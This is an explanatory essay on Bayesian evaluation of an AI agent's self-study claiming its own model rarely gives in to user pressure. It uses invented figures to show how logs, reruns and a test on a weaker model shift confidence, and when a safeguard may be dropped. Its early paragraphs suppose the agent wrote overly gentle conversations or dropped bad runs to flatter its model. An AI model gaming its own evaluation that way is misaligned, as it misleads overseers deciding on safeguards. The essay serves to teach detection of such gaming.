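Suppose an agent studies the model it runs on and reports that the model rarely gives in to user pressure. In 300 conversations, a user insisted that a correct answer was wrong, and the model abandoned its answer in six. A reader wants to judge whether the model gives in less than 5% of the time in ordinary use, and starts out thinking this is 30% likely. All these numbers are invented.

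Each row takes the evidence in the rows above it as given.

| New evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper reports 6 in 300 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| The logs show the same 300 conversations and no others | 90% | 45% | 2 | 56% |
| Outsiders rerun the conversations and get a similar rate | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 66% |
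| The test catches another developer's model that often gives in | 80% | 20% | 4 | 89% |

The paper alone is weak evidence that the model rarely gives in to users. A model that often gives in could get the same result if the agent wrote gentle conversations or dropped the bad runs. If a separate program kept the logs, readers can use them to check that the conversations took place and that no runs were dropped, but not whether real users would have pushed harder.

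The rerun makes a lucky result or a faulty grader less likely, especially if people grade the answers. But if the conversations were too gentle the first time, they will be too gentle again, which is why the chance of a similar result is as high as 60% even if the claim is false. The rerun would be even weaker evidence if the outsiders used the same agent, because the two studies would share many of their errors.

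In the last step, the outsiders test the conversations themselves by running them on another developer's model, which is known to give in about 40% of the time in ordinary use. If it gives in at close to that rate in the test, the conversations can detect the problem, and the first model's low rate is evidence that it seldom gives in. This result counts for almost as much as the first three pieces of evidence together, whose ratios multiply to 4.5.

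The test could also find that the other model gives in only 3% of the time. On the same assumptions, that result has a 20% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, so the ratio is 0.25. The probability that the claim is true drops from 66% to 33%, which is almost where the reader started. The paper was accurate, the logs were complete and the outsiders reproduced the result, but the paper's test was too easy for any of this to be good evidence for the claim.

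Readers who start with different estimates will still disagree after all four favourable results, but by less. Someone who began at 10% because they distrust models that study themselves would finish at 67%, while someone who began at 60% would finish at 96%. Running another good test could settle more of their disagreement than arguing about whether to trust agents.

Choosing the likelihoods is the hardest part, and two careful people could reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down is still useful because it makes the reader explain how the report could have come about if the claim were false. In this example, the most likely explanation was that the test was easy, and only the last step checked for that.

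### What readers can do in the time they have

A moderator with a few minutes can check whether a paper reports the number of attempts and names both the model that did the work and the model under study. If any of these is missing, the moderator can ask for it in one standard message, and the answer will help every later reader. A few minutes isn't enough to estimate a likelihood ratio, and the moderator shouldn't try. The decision to post a paper shouldn't change how likely anyone thinks its claims are to be true.

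A reviewer with a few hours should first write down the paper's main claim in one sentence, then the most likely explanation for how the paper came to be written if that claim were false. That explanation shows which part of the paper to spend the time on. The part to check is the theorem statement in a mathematics paper with Lean code, and usually the prompts in a study of behaviour.

The reviewer can then ask the authors to run their test on a model known to fail. For the invented study, that would mean another 300 conversations, which an agent could finish the same day. If the authors can't, they can still publish a narrower claim about the conversations they ran.

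Reviewers should also record what they checked. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that if a record contains only the accept or reject decision, nobody can tell a careful approval from a rubber stamp. A later reader can give much more weight to "I traced the main result to its run and read 20 conversations" than to "accept".

**A safety researcher who may rely on the result** has to decide how sure is sure enough, and that depends on the cost of being wrong. Let C be the harm from relying on the claim if it is false, and B the benefit of relying on it if it is true. Relying on it makes sense when

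probability of the claim / (1 − probability of the claim) > C / B.

Suppose a developer wants to drop a safeguard because the model supposedly resists pressure, and the harm if that claim is false would be 20 times the benefit if it is true. The odds that the claim is true need to be better than 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Even though every check went well, the invented study brought the probability to only 89%, or odds of 7.7 to 1. The safeguard should stay until the researcher has further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 2.6, perhaps from new conversations written by people who have never seen the agent's.

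The same study could be good enough for a decision with lower stakes. If a team only wants to choose which behaviour to test next, a wrong choice might waste a few days, about as much time as a right choice would save. The finding then only needs to be slightly more likely right than wrong, and the invented study met that standard once somebody had read the logs.
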